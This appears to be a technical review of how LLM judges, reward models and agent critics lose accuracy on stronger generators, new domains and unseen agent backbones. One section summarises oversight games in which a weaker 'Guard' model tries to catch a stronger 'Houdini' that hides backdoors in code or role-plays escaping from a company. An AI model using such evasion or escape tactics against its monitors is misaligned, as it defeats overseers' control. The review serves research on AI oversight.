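Developers often fine-tune a small judge on answers from the models available at the time, then use it on answers from later ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), using two groups of answer-generating models. On DeepScaleR, a collection of olympiad-style mathematics problems, models in the older, weaker group each solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and those in the newer, stronger group solved 42% to 50%.

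Three judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, were fine-tuned to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same generator. Each was trained on GPT-4o's explanations in three ways: imitating good ones (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), learning to prefer good ones over bad ones (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and both at once. A judge scored a point only if it picked the correct answer when the pair was shown in each order, so random guessing would score 25%. The weak and strong test sets used the same questions.

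These are the scores for Mistral-24B with the combined method, on questions it had not seen in training:

| Judge | Weak generators' answers | Strong generators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| Trained on weak generators' answers | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| Trained on strong generators' answers | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Singh and colleagues define several measures as differences between such scores:

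- **FutureProof** is how much better a judge trained on weak answers does on strong answers than on weak ones. Here it is 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2.
- **RefreshAdvantage** is what retraining on strong answers adds when judging strong answers, here 71.1 − 65.2 = +5.9.
- **BackCompatibility** is what the same retraining adds or costs when judging weak answers, here 68.5 − 71.4 = −2.9.
- **QuestionGen** is the judge's score on new questions minus its score on new answers to questions from its training data.

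FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of judge and training method on DeepScaleR, ranging from −0.9 to −6.2. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on old answers struggle with new ones. But the judges did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on strong generators' answers even before fine-tuning, and the average drop was about 3.5 points both before and after. FutureProof may therefore be negative mostly because strong generators' mistakes are harder to spot, rather than because the training data was outdated.

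RefreshAdvantage is better evidence of staleness because it compares two judges on the same answers. It was always positive on DeepScaleR, from 0.3 to 7.6 points. The largest gain is for Mistral-24B with DPO according to the paper's text, but for Ministral-8B with the combined method in the full results. Judges trained on strong answers generally scored higher on strong answers than on weak ones, so training can partly overcome the difficulty of judging a strong generator. The out-of-date judges were still useful. In the table, training on weak answers raised the score on strong answers by 27 points, and training on strong answers would have added only 6 more.

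Retraining did little harm to judges' ability to evaluate older models' answers. BackCompatibility ranged from −3.3 to +2.1, so a retrained judge is a reasonable replacement for the old one.

Training the old judge a little further on strong answers takes less work than training a new one. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO and report that it gives a more balanced judge, with FutureProof closer to zero for all three models. However, Llama-3.1-8B improved on strong answers by 3.3 points, Mistral-24B by only 0.7, and Ministral-8B not at all. For the last two, FutureProof rose mainly because the judges got worse on weak answers. All three still scored well below judges trained on strong answers from the start.

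Unfamiliar questions often reduced fine-tuned judges' accuracy more than unfamiliar generators did. In 17 of 18 cases on DeepScaleR, QuestionGen was negative, meaning the judge scored lower on new questions than on new answers to questions it had trained on. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B, from 81.3% to 71.1%. Before fine-tuning, the judges did about equally well on both sets, so the sets were similar in difficulty. A test that reuses training questions will therefore make a fine-tuned judge look better than it is, even if every answer is new.

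Singh and colleagues also ran the experiment with two of the judges on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. The FutureProof scores were again all negative, but none was below −1.8. With 2,500 pairs in each test, a score has a standard error of about one point, so most of these losses, taken individually, could be noise. The accuracy a judge loses when the subject changes is a separate matter from its accuracy with a stronger generator.

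### Oversight as a game between unequal players

These experiments compare a few generators at a time. To predict what happens as the gap widens, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrowed the Elo rating system from chess. A "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and each model gets a separate rating for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is

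$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ is the Guard's rating and $E_H$ the Houdini's. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9%.

Greater general ability doesn't always make a model better at a particular game. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens once the model plays as well as the game allows. They measure general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies.

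On the rising part of both lines, the Houdini's advantage is

$$E_H - E_G = c + m_H\,\Delta + (m_H - m_G)\,g$$

where $g$ is the Guard's general ability, $\Delta$ is how far the Houdini exceeds it, $m_G$ and $m_H$ are the slopes of the two lines, and $c$ is the advantage that the game's rules give the Houdini. If the slopes are equal, only the gap matters. If they differ, a fixed gap can become safer or more dangerous as both models improve. And if the Houdini's slope is zero, making the Houdini more capable does not hurt the Guard at all.

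Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to four games:

| Game | What the Houdini must do | Houdini's rating as ability grows | Guard's rating as ability grows | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid detection by five villagers | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argue for an assigned answer before a judge | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a working program | Rises steeply | Nearly flat | 10.0% |
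| Wargames | Escape from a company in a role-played scenario | Flat | Rises | 9.4% |

The percentages assume a chain of oversight rather than a weak Guard facing a strong Houdini directly. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every link has to hold. The number of links was chosen to give the best odds, and a single link was among the options, so direct oversight would do no better. The 51.7% for Debate is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge that guessed would win half the time.

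In Wargames the slopes favour the Guard, yet oversight has the lowest estimated success, so the Guard's starting disadvantage must be large. In Backdoor Code the slopes favour the Houdini more and more as both models improve. More capable models were more often able to write a backdoor that passed the program's unit tests and also failed on the chosen input, but they did not hide their backdoors any better. When a weak Houdini couldn't write a working backdoor, the Guard won by default. The Guard's win rate therefore depends on both its own skill at detection and the Houdini's skill at programming, much as plain accuracy depends on both the judge's skill and the generator's.

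The backdoor result conflicts with the finding that strong generators' ordinary mistakes are harder to spot. The backdoors' simplicity may explain the conflict, since Engels and colleagues note that many of them would be obvious to a person.

The estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the models in the study spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, from 1,103 to 1,377. The fitted lines rest on the assumption that no rating levels off outside that range. The Houdinis were also prompted, rather than trained, to beat the Guard. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, reports that learned verifiers lose accuracy as a policy changes in training. A further question is whether the capability gap or the judge itself determines how much accuracy they lose.

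### What else changes with the generator

A stronger generator usually differs from a weaker one in several ways at once, and any of them can alter a judge's error rate.

Errors in the answer key distort a judge's measured false-positive rate far more when the generator is strong. Suppose a grading program marks 1% of correct answers as wrong, and a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 30% of the time, the judge's measured false-positive rate is still about 20%. If the generator is right 95% of the time, the rate rises to 32%, because about one in six of the answers marked wrong is correct. Zhou and colleagues rechecked the answers marked wrong with several other programs and two language models. This should have removed most of the errors, but any that remained would have raised the measured rate most for the strongest generators.

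Zhou and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both controlled for problem difficulty by using the same problems for every generator. Without this control, comparisons can mislead in ways that differ between judges. The two reasoning judges in *Variation in Verification* rejected more wrong answers on easy problems than on hard ones, so they would look worse at judging a strong generator merely because its errors come from harder problems.

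Newer models also format their answers differently. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that changes in formatting reduced judges' reliability more than changes in meaning did. A new way of working may also lead to errors. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), language models compared other models' solutions to easy problems to predict how well those models would do on hard ones. This was the best method tested, but judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Those judges were rating ability rather than checking correctness, so the result only hints that a judge may misread a kind of output it has rarely seen.

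In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Part of that gap may well arise because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that judges that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Family can't be the whole explanation, though, since nearly all the judges became worse at catching stronger generators' errors.

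*Verification Mirage* (2026) shows how to separate these influences. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each judged the same wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. A statistical model estimated how lenient each judge was overall and how easily each model's errors passed with any judge. After allowing for both, judges were still more likely to accept their own errors.

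A judge that accepts every answer looks stable because its false-positive rate is 100% on every generator, and its plain accuracy rises as generators improve. Less extreme cases are common. Iyengar examined verdicts by eight language models on mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-70B. On average they accepted 93% of the correct solutions and 51% of the wrong ones, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong solutions. Taking a majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong solutions to 53%. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong solutions by a quarter.

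A developer who switches to a stronger generator therefore has to measure the judge again, using the new generator's own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that artificial errors and errors from other models are not adequate substitutes, because a judge can be excellent at catching those and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. The test requires more labelled answers as generators improve. With 100 wrong answers, the standard error on a false-positive rate near 50% is five percentage points. Getting 100 wrong answers takes about 143 labelled answers from a generator that is right 30% of the time, and 2,000 from one that is right 95% of the time.

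## How much accuracy a judge loses in a new domain

A judge can also become less accurate when the subject changes but the generator stays the same. Domain drop-off is how much less accurate a judge is in a new domain than in the one used to tune it. Tuning can mean changing the judge's weights, fitting a small classifier to its internal activations, or choosing its prompt and threshold.

The standard way to measure the drop in accuracy is leave-one-domain-out testing. Researchers with data from several domains tune the judge on all but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat until they have left out each domain once.

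Nothing from the held-out domain should influence the judge, but this is easy to get wrong. *The Formalism Trap* (2026) reports a held-out test of a model that predicts when judges will fail. The model's inputs come from 531 categories, which the researchers fitted to all three of their datasets before holding one out, so the held-out dataset was not entirely new. Choosing settings by their score on the held-out domain causes a similar leak. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, Hallmen and André (2026) avoided this by running a second leave-one-domain-out test among the training domains to choose which judges to include.

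The judge's accuracy in its original domain should also be measured on unseen questions, because the accuracy loss that Singh and colleagues found on new questions is unrelated to the domain.

### Harder material or failed transfer

Suppose a judge scores 90% at home and 75% in a new domain. The new domain may be harder for any judge, or the judge's skill may not have transferred. To separate the two, researchers can tune another copy of the judge on the new domain and test it there. If that copy scores 80%, the drop splits as follows:

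$$\underbrace{90-75}_{\text{drop}} = \underbrace{(90-80)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(80-75)}_{\text{failed transfer}}$$

Of the fifteen points of accuracy lost, ten are due to the difficulty of the new domain and five to failed transfer. Tuning the judge on examples from the new domain would recover only the five. Recovering the other ten would take a more capable judge or a better way of judging.

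The loss can also be expressed as a share of above-chance accuracy, which is easier to compare than raw points when the chance level differs between domains. If guessing scores 50%, the judge is 40 points above chance in its home domain and 25 in the new one. It has therefore lost 37.5% of its above-chance accuracy, 25% to difficulty and 12.5% to failed transfer. It still has 25/30, or 83%, of the above-chance accuracy of the copy tuned on the new domain.

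Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report all the figures needed for this calculation in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their judge decides whether an answer meets one criterion in a rubric, such as mentioning a particular fact. They froze Qwen3-1.7B's weights and trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict GPT-4o's verdicts. They trained one probe on science rubrics and another on medical ones, then tested both on each subject and scored them by macro-F1.

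| Probe | At home | In the new domain | Probe tuned on the new domain | Drop | Difficulty | Failed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science to medicine | 0.754 | 0.718 | 0.782 | 0.036 | −0.028 | 0.064 |
| Medicine to science | 0.782 | 0.702 | 0.754 | 0.080 | 0.028 | 0.052 |

After adjusting for subject difficulty, the science probe transfers slightly worse than the medical probe. Its raw drop in accuracy is less than half the medical probe's, but medicine is the easier subject for these probes, which hides part of the science probe's failure to transfer.

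The result also depends on whether the probes are compared on individual verdicts or on whole answers. Xie and colleagues combine the criterion scores into one score for the whole answer, which a policy would receive as its reward. On medicine, the science probe's combined scores had a correlation of 0.789 with GPT-4o's, compared with 0.620 for the medical probe, even though the science probe was worse at individual verdicts. This may be partly because verdicts depend on a cut-off chosen with data from the probe's own domain, while the combined scores don't. All these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, whose verdicts could be less reliable in one subject than in the other.

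### When the in-domain judge is not a ceiling

The calculation assumes that the judge tuned on the new domain is about as good as a judge of its kind can be there, which can be false when there is little data. Hallmen and André had 195 simulated counselling sessions, recorded at one German university: 57 consultations about tick bites, 53 about vaccination and 85 parent-teacher meetings. Three small language models answered questions about each transcript, such as how well the student showed empathy, and one of them answered two sets of questions. They then trained a statistical model to predict an expert's overall rating from these answers and some measurements of voice and facial expression.

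A statistical model trained on two sets of sessions and tested on the third made predictions that had an average rank correlation of 0.533 with the experts' ratings. When the model was trained within the third set, using cross-validation, the correlation was 0.420. The formula above would therefore give a negative value for failed transfer, because the model did better when trained on the other two sets.

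The in-domain models may have scored lower mainly because they had only 42 to 68 training sessions, compared with 110 to 142 for the others, though training on the other sets still gave 0.506 when the numbers were equal. Scoring both kinds of model on the same small groups of sessions reduced the gap from 0.113 to 0.065, and without the voice and facial measurements it fell to 0.006. The safest reading is that in-domain training brought no advantage here, not that it did harm. A weak in-domain judge makes transfer look better than it is, much as a badly trained ceiling model inflates PGR.

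### Finding an error and locating it

A judge can transfer well to a new domain on one part of its job and badly on another. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to read the record of an agent's work, decide whether anything had gone wrong, and identify the first faulty step so that the agent could retry from there. The data came from five domains: reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. Half of the 63,484 records were successful runs. To make the other half, the researchers altered one step of a successful run and had a language model continue from there. Some altered runs failed, some included unnecessary steps, and in others the agent continued when it should have stopped.

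For the transfer test, they left out the embodied tasks and trained on the other four domains.

| Test on embodied tasks | Untuned | Tuned on the other four domains | Tuned on all five | Share of the tuning benefit that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an error (macro-F1) | 70.89 | 83.09 | 83.84 | 94% |
| Locating the error | 11.48 | 38.25 | 52.54 | 65% |

To score on the second test, the judge had to name the exact step and describe the error in words that roughly matched the reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that locating errors depends more on how they look in a particular domain. A developer who only wants to know which runs to discard could probably use the transferred judge. However, a developer who wants to restart runs from the faulty step would gain a lot from embodied examples.

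The 94% figure may be too optimistic for real use. The researchers introduced errors in the same way in all five domains, including the held-out one, so any telltale signs of that procedure would carry over along with real skill at detecting errors. They also report this test for only one held-out domain.

### Transfer that works in one direction

Datasets with the same purpose can still be very different domains. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges to classify records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, using three benchmarks: ASSEBench (2,293 annotated records), R-Judge (569 annotated records) and Pre-Ex-Bench (plans into which a program has inserted risks). They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their new method, also called TRACE, which condenses each record into 16 learned vectors and gives the judge both the vectors and the full record.

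After training on ASSEBench, both the ordinary judge and TRACE did well on R-Judge, which the researchers attribute to similar records and risks in the two datasets. On Pre-Ex-Bench, the ordinary judge lost a lot of accuracy and TRACE lost less. When trained on Pre-Ex-Bench and tested on ASSEBench, the ordinary judge gave nearly every record the same verdict, while TRACE still worked. Artificial risks may share regular patterns that a judge can learn to spot instead of learning what makes behaviour unsafe. Real records lack those patterns, so a judge trained on them has to learn something more general.

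Testing whether a model transfers better between similar domains requires comparing different training domains on the same test domain, because some test domains are easier to predict than others. In the counselling study, Hallmen and André also trained on one set of sessions at a time. Transfer averaged 0.477 between the two medical sets and 0.558 between a medical set and the parent-teacher set, which could suggest that less similar domains transfer better. But ratings in the parent-teacher set were the easiest to predict, whatever the training data, and this raised the second average. On the tick-bite consultations, a model trained on the other medical set, the vaccination sessions, scored 0.485 and one trained on parent-teacher meetings scored 0.488, so the more similar training set gave no advantage.

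### Process reward models outside mathematics

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and an outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score. Developers have trained process reward models mostly on mathematics, where step-by-step labels are easiest to get. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested several of them on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, which cover 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each question. A plain majority vote picks the most common answer. The weighted version adds up the reward model's scores for the solutions behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, one of the best of these models:

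| Subject | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | 67.20 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 61.47 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 60.67 | +2.00 |
| Law | 35.93 | 36.28 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | 45.17 | +0.34 |
| History | 49.20 | 49.40 | +0.20 |

Each subject had about 150 questions, so one question is worth about 0.7 percentage points. The gains in law, philosophy and history are each less than one question, and the gain in mathematics is only about seven questions.

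The small gains in law are mostly a failure of transfer, because a reward model trained on more subjects can gain much more there. Zeng and colleagues trained a mathematics model further on solutions from all 14 subjects. In their main comparison on law, this model beat majority voting by 7.9 points. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a mathematics model without that extra training, beat it by 1.3 points, about a sixth as much.

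Training the broader model still required answer keys. A larger Llama model labelled the steps after it was given the correct answers and definitions of good and bad steps. The researchers checked a sample of the solutions it had passed as correct and agreed with 83% of those judgments. When the model had neither the answers nor the definitions, agreement on the same sample fell to 7%.

The type of judge that works best in mathematics may not work best in other subjects, even after training on them. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four types: process and outcome models that output only scores, and versions of both that write out their reasoning first. In mathematics, score-only process models beat score-only outcome models. Across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, those two performed about equally. Process models that wrote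 out their reasoning did poorly there, and outcome models that did so performed best overall, with gains in every subject.

Lee and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that step labels outside mathematics usually come from a language model and contain more mistakes. The second is that solutions to the harder questions are longer, which gives a process model more chances to go wrong. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, a correct 10-step solution passes 82% of the time, but a correct 50-step solution passes only 36% of the time. A process model that stops at the first error will also reject a solution in which the solver notices and corrects a mistake.

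Training a process model on something less tied to the subject may help. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains the model to judge whether each step follows coherently from the previous ones, rather than whether it is correct in isolation, and reports consistent gains outside mathematics. Newer models also seem to transfer better. In *GPRM* (2026), a process reward model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.71 on mathematics, 0.67 on MMLU-Pro, 0.65 on programming and 0.58 on GPQA's science questions. The GPQA score is probably low because the questions are hard. A general reward model with 70 billion parameters fell even further on them, from 0.79 on mathematics to 0.59.

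### Fine-tuned judges against prompted ones

Fine-tuning a judge for one domain can make it worse in another. *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025) describes ChartJudge-2B, a model fine-tuned to judge answers about charts. It did better on charts than the untuned model it came from, but significantly worse at choosing the better of two captions for images of molecules.

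Larger fine-tuned judges have the same problem. In *JudgePanel* (2026), models specialised in judging, including two with 70 billion parameters, did not consistently beat general models with a suitable prompt across four benchmarks. The paper's own fine-tuned judge did beat them, even before any adaptation to the test domains, so the weakness seems to come from how developers trained the other judges rather than from fine-tuning itself.

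Some evidence favours fine-tuned judges, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy, and a judge that applies the same wrong rule every time would also be consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter judge roughly halved its inconsistency, from 0.530 to 0.245, with improvements in all five categories, including mathematics and safety.

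Prompted judges also vary in accuracy across domains, even though they have no fine-tuning that could fail to transfer. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small models as judges without training them for the task. The best scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The gap between mathematics and general tasks ranged from under 10% to nearly 40%, depending on the model family.

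The best setting also varied by domain. Of 13 judges tested both ways, 8 did better on mathematics when they gave a verdict within ten tokens, and 8 did better on general tasks when they could reason at length. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%. A developer who chose the quick setting because it worked on mathematics would see a large drop in accuracy in the new domain, which allowing longer reasoning could fix.

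### What a table of domain results needs

A table that gives only a judge's accuracy in each domain is hard to interpret. It should also give the accuracy of a judge tuned on that domain, to distinguish failed transfer from a harder domain, and the accuracy of the untuned model, to show whether tuning helped. In the earlier example, the judge scored 75% in a new domain where an in-domain judge scored 80%. If the untuned model scores 65% there, two-thirds of the possible benefit of tuning transferred. If it scores 78%, tuning on the old domain lowered accuracy, and the developer should use the untuned model instead.

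The table should also show errors separately for correct and wrong outputs, or for safe and unsafe ones. In additional tests by Hong and colleagues, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 57.8% on Pre-Ex-Bench but caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe records. Calling every record safe would have given almost exactly the same accuracy. The untuned model caught 20% of the unsafe records.

The table should include the result for the worst domain as well as the average. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts which of ten language models will judge a given text reliably and averages those models' scores. They held out each of four summary datasets in turn and measured the rank correlation between the system's scores and human ratings of each summary's faithfulness to its source. They compared the system with a fixed jury.

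| Held-out dataset | Selected judges | Fixed jury | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | +0.06 |
| SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | −0.05 |
| TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | +0.03 |
| UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0.605 | 0.570 | +0.035 |

Selecting judges does better than using the fixed jury on average. SummEval is the only dataset where it does worse, which makes it the worst case for someone choosing between the two methods. The system's lowest score is on TL;DR, where it still beats the fixed jury. That score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on the system at all.

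### From tested domains to an untested one

A judge's average accuracy over several domains can be precise and still be a poor guide to its accuracy in the next one. Suppose a judge's accuracy in five held-out domains averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 8 points between domains. The standard error of the average is about 3.6 points. But if accuracy across domains follows a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for one new domain extends about 24 points either side of the average, so accuracy there could be as low as 56%. Narrowing this interval much would require testing more domains, since adding questions in the same five would barely change it.

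A simpler calculation does not assume a normal distribution. If a new domain comes from the same pool as k tested domains, it has a 1 in (k + 1) chance of being worse than all of them. With five tested domains, that chance is 1 in 6. Reducing it to 1 in 20 takes 19 domains, more than any of the experiments above covered.

Both calculations assume that the tested domains are a random sample of the domains where people will use the judge. They rarely are, because researchers choose domains that have answer keys or expert ratings. Hallmen and André caution that transfer to a fourth domain is untested, and their three sets of sessions share a university, a language and a role-play format.

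The average is more useful to someone who will use the judge across many domains like the tested ones and cares only about the total number of mistakes, because good and bad domains partly cancel out. It doesn't justify relying on the judge in a single domain where mistakes are serious. A small test in that domain is far more useful for that decision. If the judge's accuracy there is around 80%, testing it on 200 labelled answers gives an estimate with a standard error of about three percentage points.

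## Judging agents built on a model the judge has not seen

Developers often replace an agent's underlying model but keep its tools, prompts and tasks. A judge tuned on runs by the old model then has to assess a model it has never seen. The new model is usually stronger, and stronger models' mistakes tend to be harder to spot. It may also work differently, which matters more when judging agents than when judging short answers, because the judge reads every step of an agent's work.

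### What the record gives away

At each step, an agent's backbone model writes an action, such as a command or a tool call, often with some reasoning, and the environment returns a result. The judge reads the record of these steps along with any messages from the user. These records can be very long. In the coding work studied in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they averaged 38,000 tokens per request.

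A judge needs to see an agent's steps because a faulty run can end with the same reply as a correct one. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, a judge with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the clean runs just as often because its input was the same for both, so these rates don't show that it detected the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

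The steps also reveal which model took them. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models browse websites through the same scaffold and trained a classifier to identify each model from the type and timing of its clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. F1 reached 96% for the most recognisable model, where guessing would score about 7%. When the scaffold changed, the classifier did little better than chance, so the patterns it had learned were specific to the combination of model and scaffold. Timing was the strongest clue, and a judge that reads only text may not see it. But a classifier retrained on artificially delayed actions recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on the actions themselves.

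A tuned judge can use such a fingerprint as a shortcut. Suppose half its tuning records come from backbone A, which succeeds 80% of the time, and half from backbone B, which succeeds 40% of the time. A judge that accepts every run by A and rejects every run by B has an accuracy of 70% and an AUC of 0.71, although it can't tell either model's good runs from its bad ones. Computing AUC separately for each backbone reveals this, because both values would be 0.50. The judge would be useless on a third backbone. The AI agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment took the same shortcut when they grouped programs by the model that wrote them.

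A judge could also seem to transfer well just by recognising hard tasks, because tasks that are hard for one backbone are often hard for the next. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that used only fixed properties of a task, available before any agent started on it. It reached an AUC of 0.841 on unseen issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, which is within the range for systems that read the agent's record. Comparing several runs of the same task removes this advantage.

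### The cross-backbone test

The cross-backbone test is leave-one-domain-out testing with backbones in place of domains. Researchers tune one copy of the judge on records from every backbone except one and a second copy on records from all of them, then test both on the omitted backbone. The second copy's score minus the first's is the drop in score from leaving that backbone out of tuning. The scaffold and tasks have to stay the same throughout, or the difference could also reflect changes in them.

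Leaving one agent out of the training data doesn't always leave out its underlying model, because another agent may use the same model in a different scaffold. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats each pairing of a scaffold and a model as one agent and leaves out one agent at a time, with stricter controls against leakage on two of its three benchmarks. Its predictors are small classifiers, not language models, that monitor the left-out agent's runs and stop a run once the outcome seems clear. On SWE-bench Verified, they stopped about 35% of runs and predicted the outcome correctly in 95% of those. They were trained on other agents' attempts at the same tasks, so part of their success probably comes from having learned which tasks are hard.

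### A critic that helped with one Claude model and not the other

Wang and colleagues trained a judge, which they call a critic, on records from OpenHands, a scaffold for coding agents. The success label was code survival, the share of an agent's code that remained in the final merged version. Because only about 4% of the roughly 152,000 records had this label, they had OpenAI's o3 annotate every record for 24 rubric features, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or frustrating the user. They trained some critics to predict only success and others to predict the rubric features as well.

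Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then each attempted the SWE-bench Verified issues four times in OpenHands, and the critics picked the run they scored highest. For issues where some runs succeeded and others failed, the table shows how many percentage points more often the critics' picks succeeded than random picks.

| Critic's training | Sonnet 4.5, best of 4 | Opus 4.5, best of 4 | Both models, best of 8 |
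|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Success labels only | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Rubrics, success means all code survived | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Rubrics, success means at least half survived | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Rubrics, predicting the share that survived | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

The critic trained only on success labels was the best of the five on Sonnet but did much worse than random choice on Opus. This suggests that it had learned some cue that accompanies success in Sonnet's runs and failure in Opus's. If Opus's runs were merely harder to judge, the critic's gain over random choice should have fallen only towards zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on success labels alone made the critic overfit to a particular backbone model, and that rubrics direct it towards failures that look alike whichever model produces them.

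The evidence for rubrics is weaker than that conclusion implies. One of the three rubric critics also did slightly worse than random on Opus. The set for both models contains 148 issues, and the set for either model alone can't be larger, so each gain or loss has a standard error of at least about four points. The 8.1-point loss is therefore at most about two standard errors from zero, and the best rubric critic's gains on each model alone are within one standard error of zero.

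In the last column, the critic chooses among runs by both models, so it can also gain by favouring the model that solves more issues. This may be why +15.9 is so much larger than +3.9 or +2.6. Favouring the model that solves fewer issues could explain why the critic in the bottom row did slightly better than chance on each backbone but far worse when it had to compare them.

AUC across all the runs doesn't show these differences. The success-only critic and the best rubric critic both had an AUC of 0.62 on the SWE-bench runs, but their picks from eight runs succeeded 63.6% and 73.8% of the time, respectively. The researchers also didn't run a leave-one-out test, which would have meant removing a backbone from the training data and measuring the effect.

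### A held-out backbone that cost little

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison. Its lead author also led TrajAD, which used artificial faults. In *OpenClawBench*, six open-weight models made their own mistakes on tool-use tasks from a public benchmark, all in the OpenClaw scaffold. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to detect process anomalies, such as ignoring an error or changing data before resolving an ambiguity. Agents sometimes completed their tasks despite these anomalies, which occurred in 9.3% of the runs that passed.

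The detector had an F1 of 0.793 on 455 records from gpt-oss-20B when trained on all six backbones, and 0.767 when trained on only the five other than gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5.4, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 0.483.

The 455 records included 73 labelled anomalies, and the detector that had never seen gpt-oss-20B also flagged 73 records. Its F1 implies that 56 of those flags were correct. About two more correct flags would have made up the loss of 0.026. The result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a somewhat larger loss.

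Which backbone the researchers left out also matters. With all six in training, F1 ranged from 0.633 on DeepSeek-R1 to 0.810 on one of the Qwen models, a spread nearly seven times as large as the loss. The detector did second best on gpt-oss-20B, the backbone they left out, so it may have been one of the easier ones to transfer to. Holding out DeepSeek-R1 would have been a harder test.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the labels. They matched the final human verdict on 280 of 300 records, or 93.3%. That is only slightly better than labelling every record normal, which would have matched 91.7% because the humans judged 275 of the records to be normal. The researchers also used the test records to choose the training schedule and checkpoint, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the detector's scores.

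### Why the two results differ

| | Wang and colleagues | *OpenClawBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fixing problems in software repositories | Using tools to answer requests |
| Judge's decision | Which of several runs succeeded | Whether a run contains an anomaly |
| Labels | Surviving code, with or without rubrics | Anomalies found by a model reading the record |
| Backbones in tuning | Not varied | Five, compared with six |
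| Test backbones | Two from the same developer | One from a developer absent from tuning |

A shared developer is a poor guide to how similar two backbones will appear to a judge. The success-only critic improved results on one Claude model and worsened them on another of the same generation, while the anomaly detector worked well on gpt-oss-20B, whose developer it had not seen before. *OpenClawBench* converted all records to a common format and matched up different names for the same tool, which may partly explain the detector's result. These steps remove some of what distinguishes one model's records from another's, so gpt-oss-20B may have looked more familiar to the detector than it would have in raw records.

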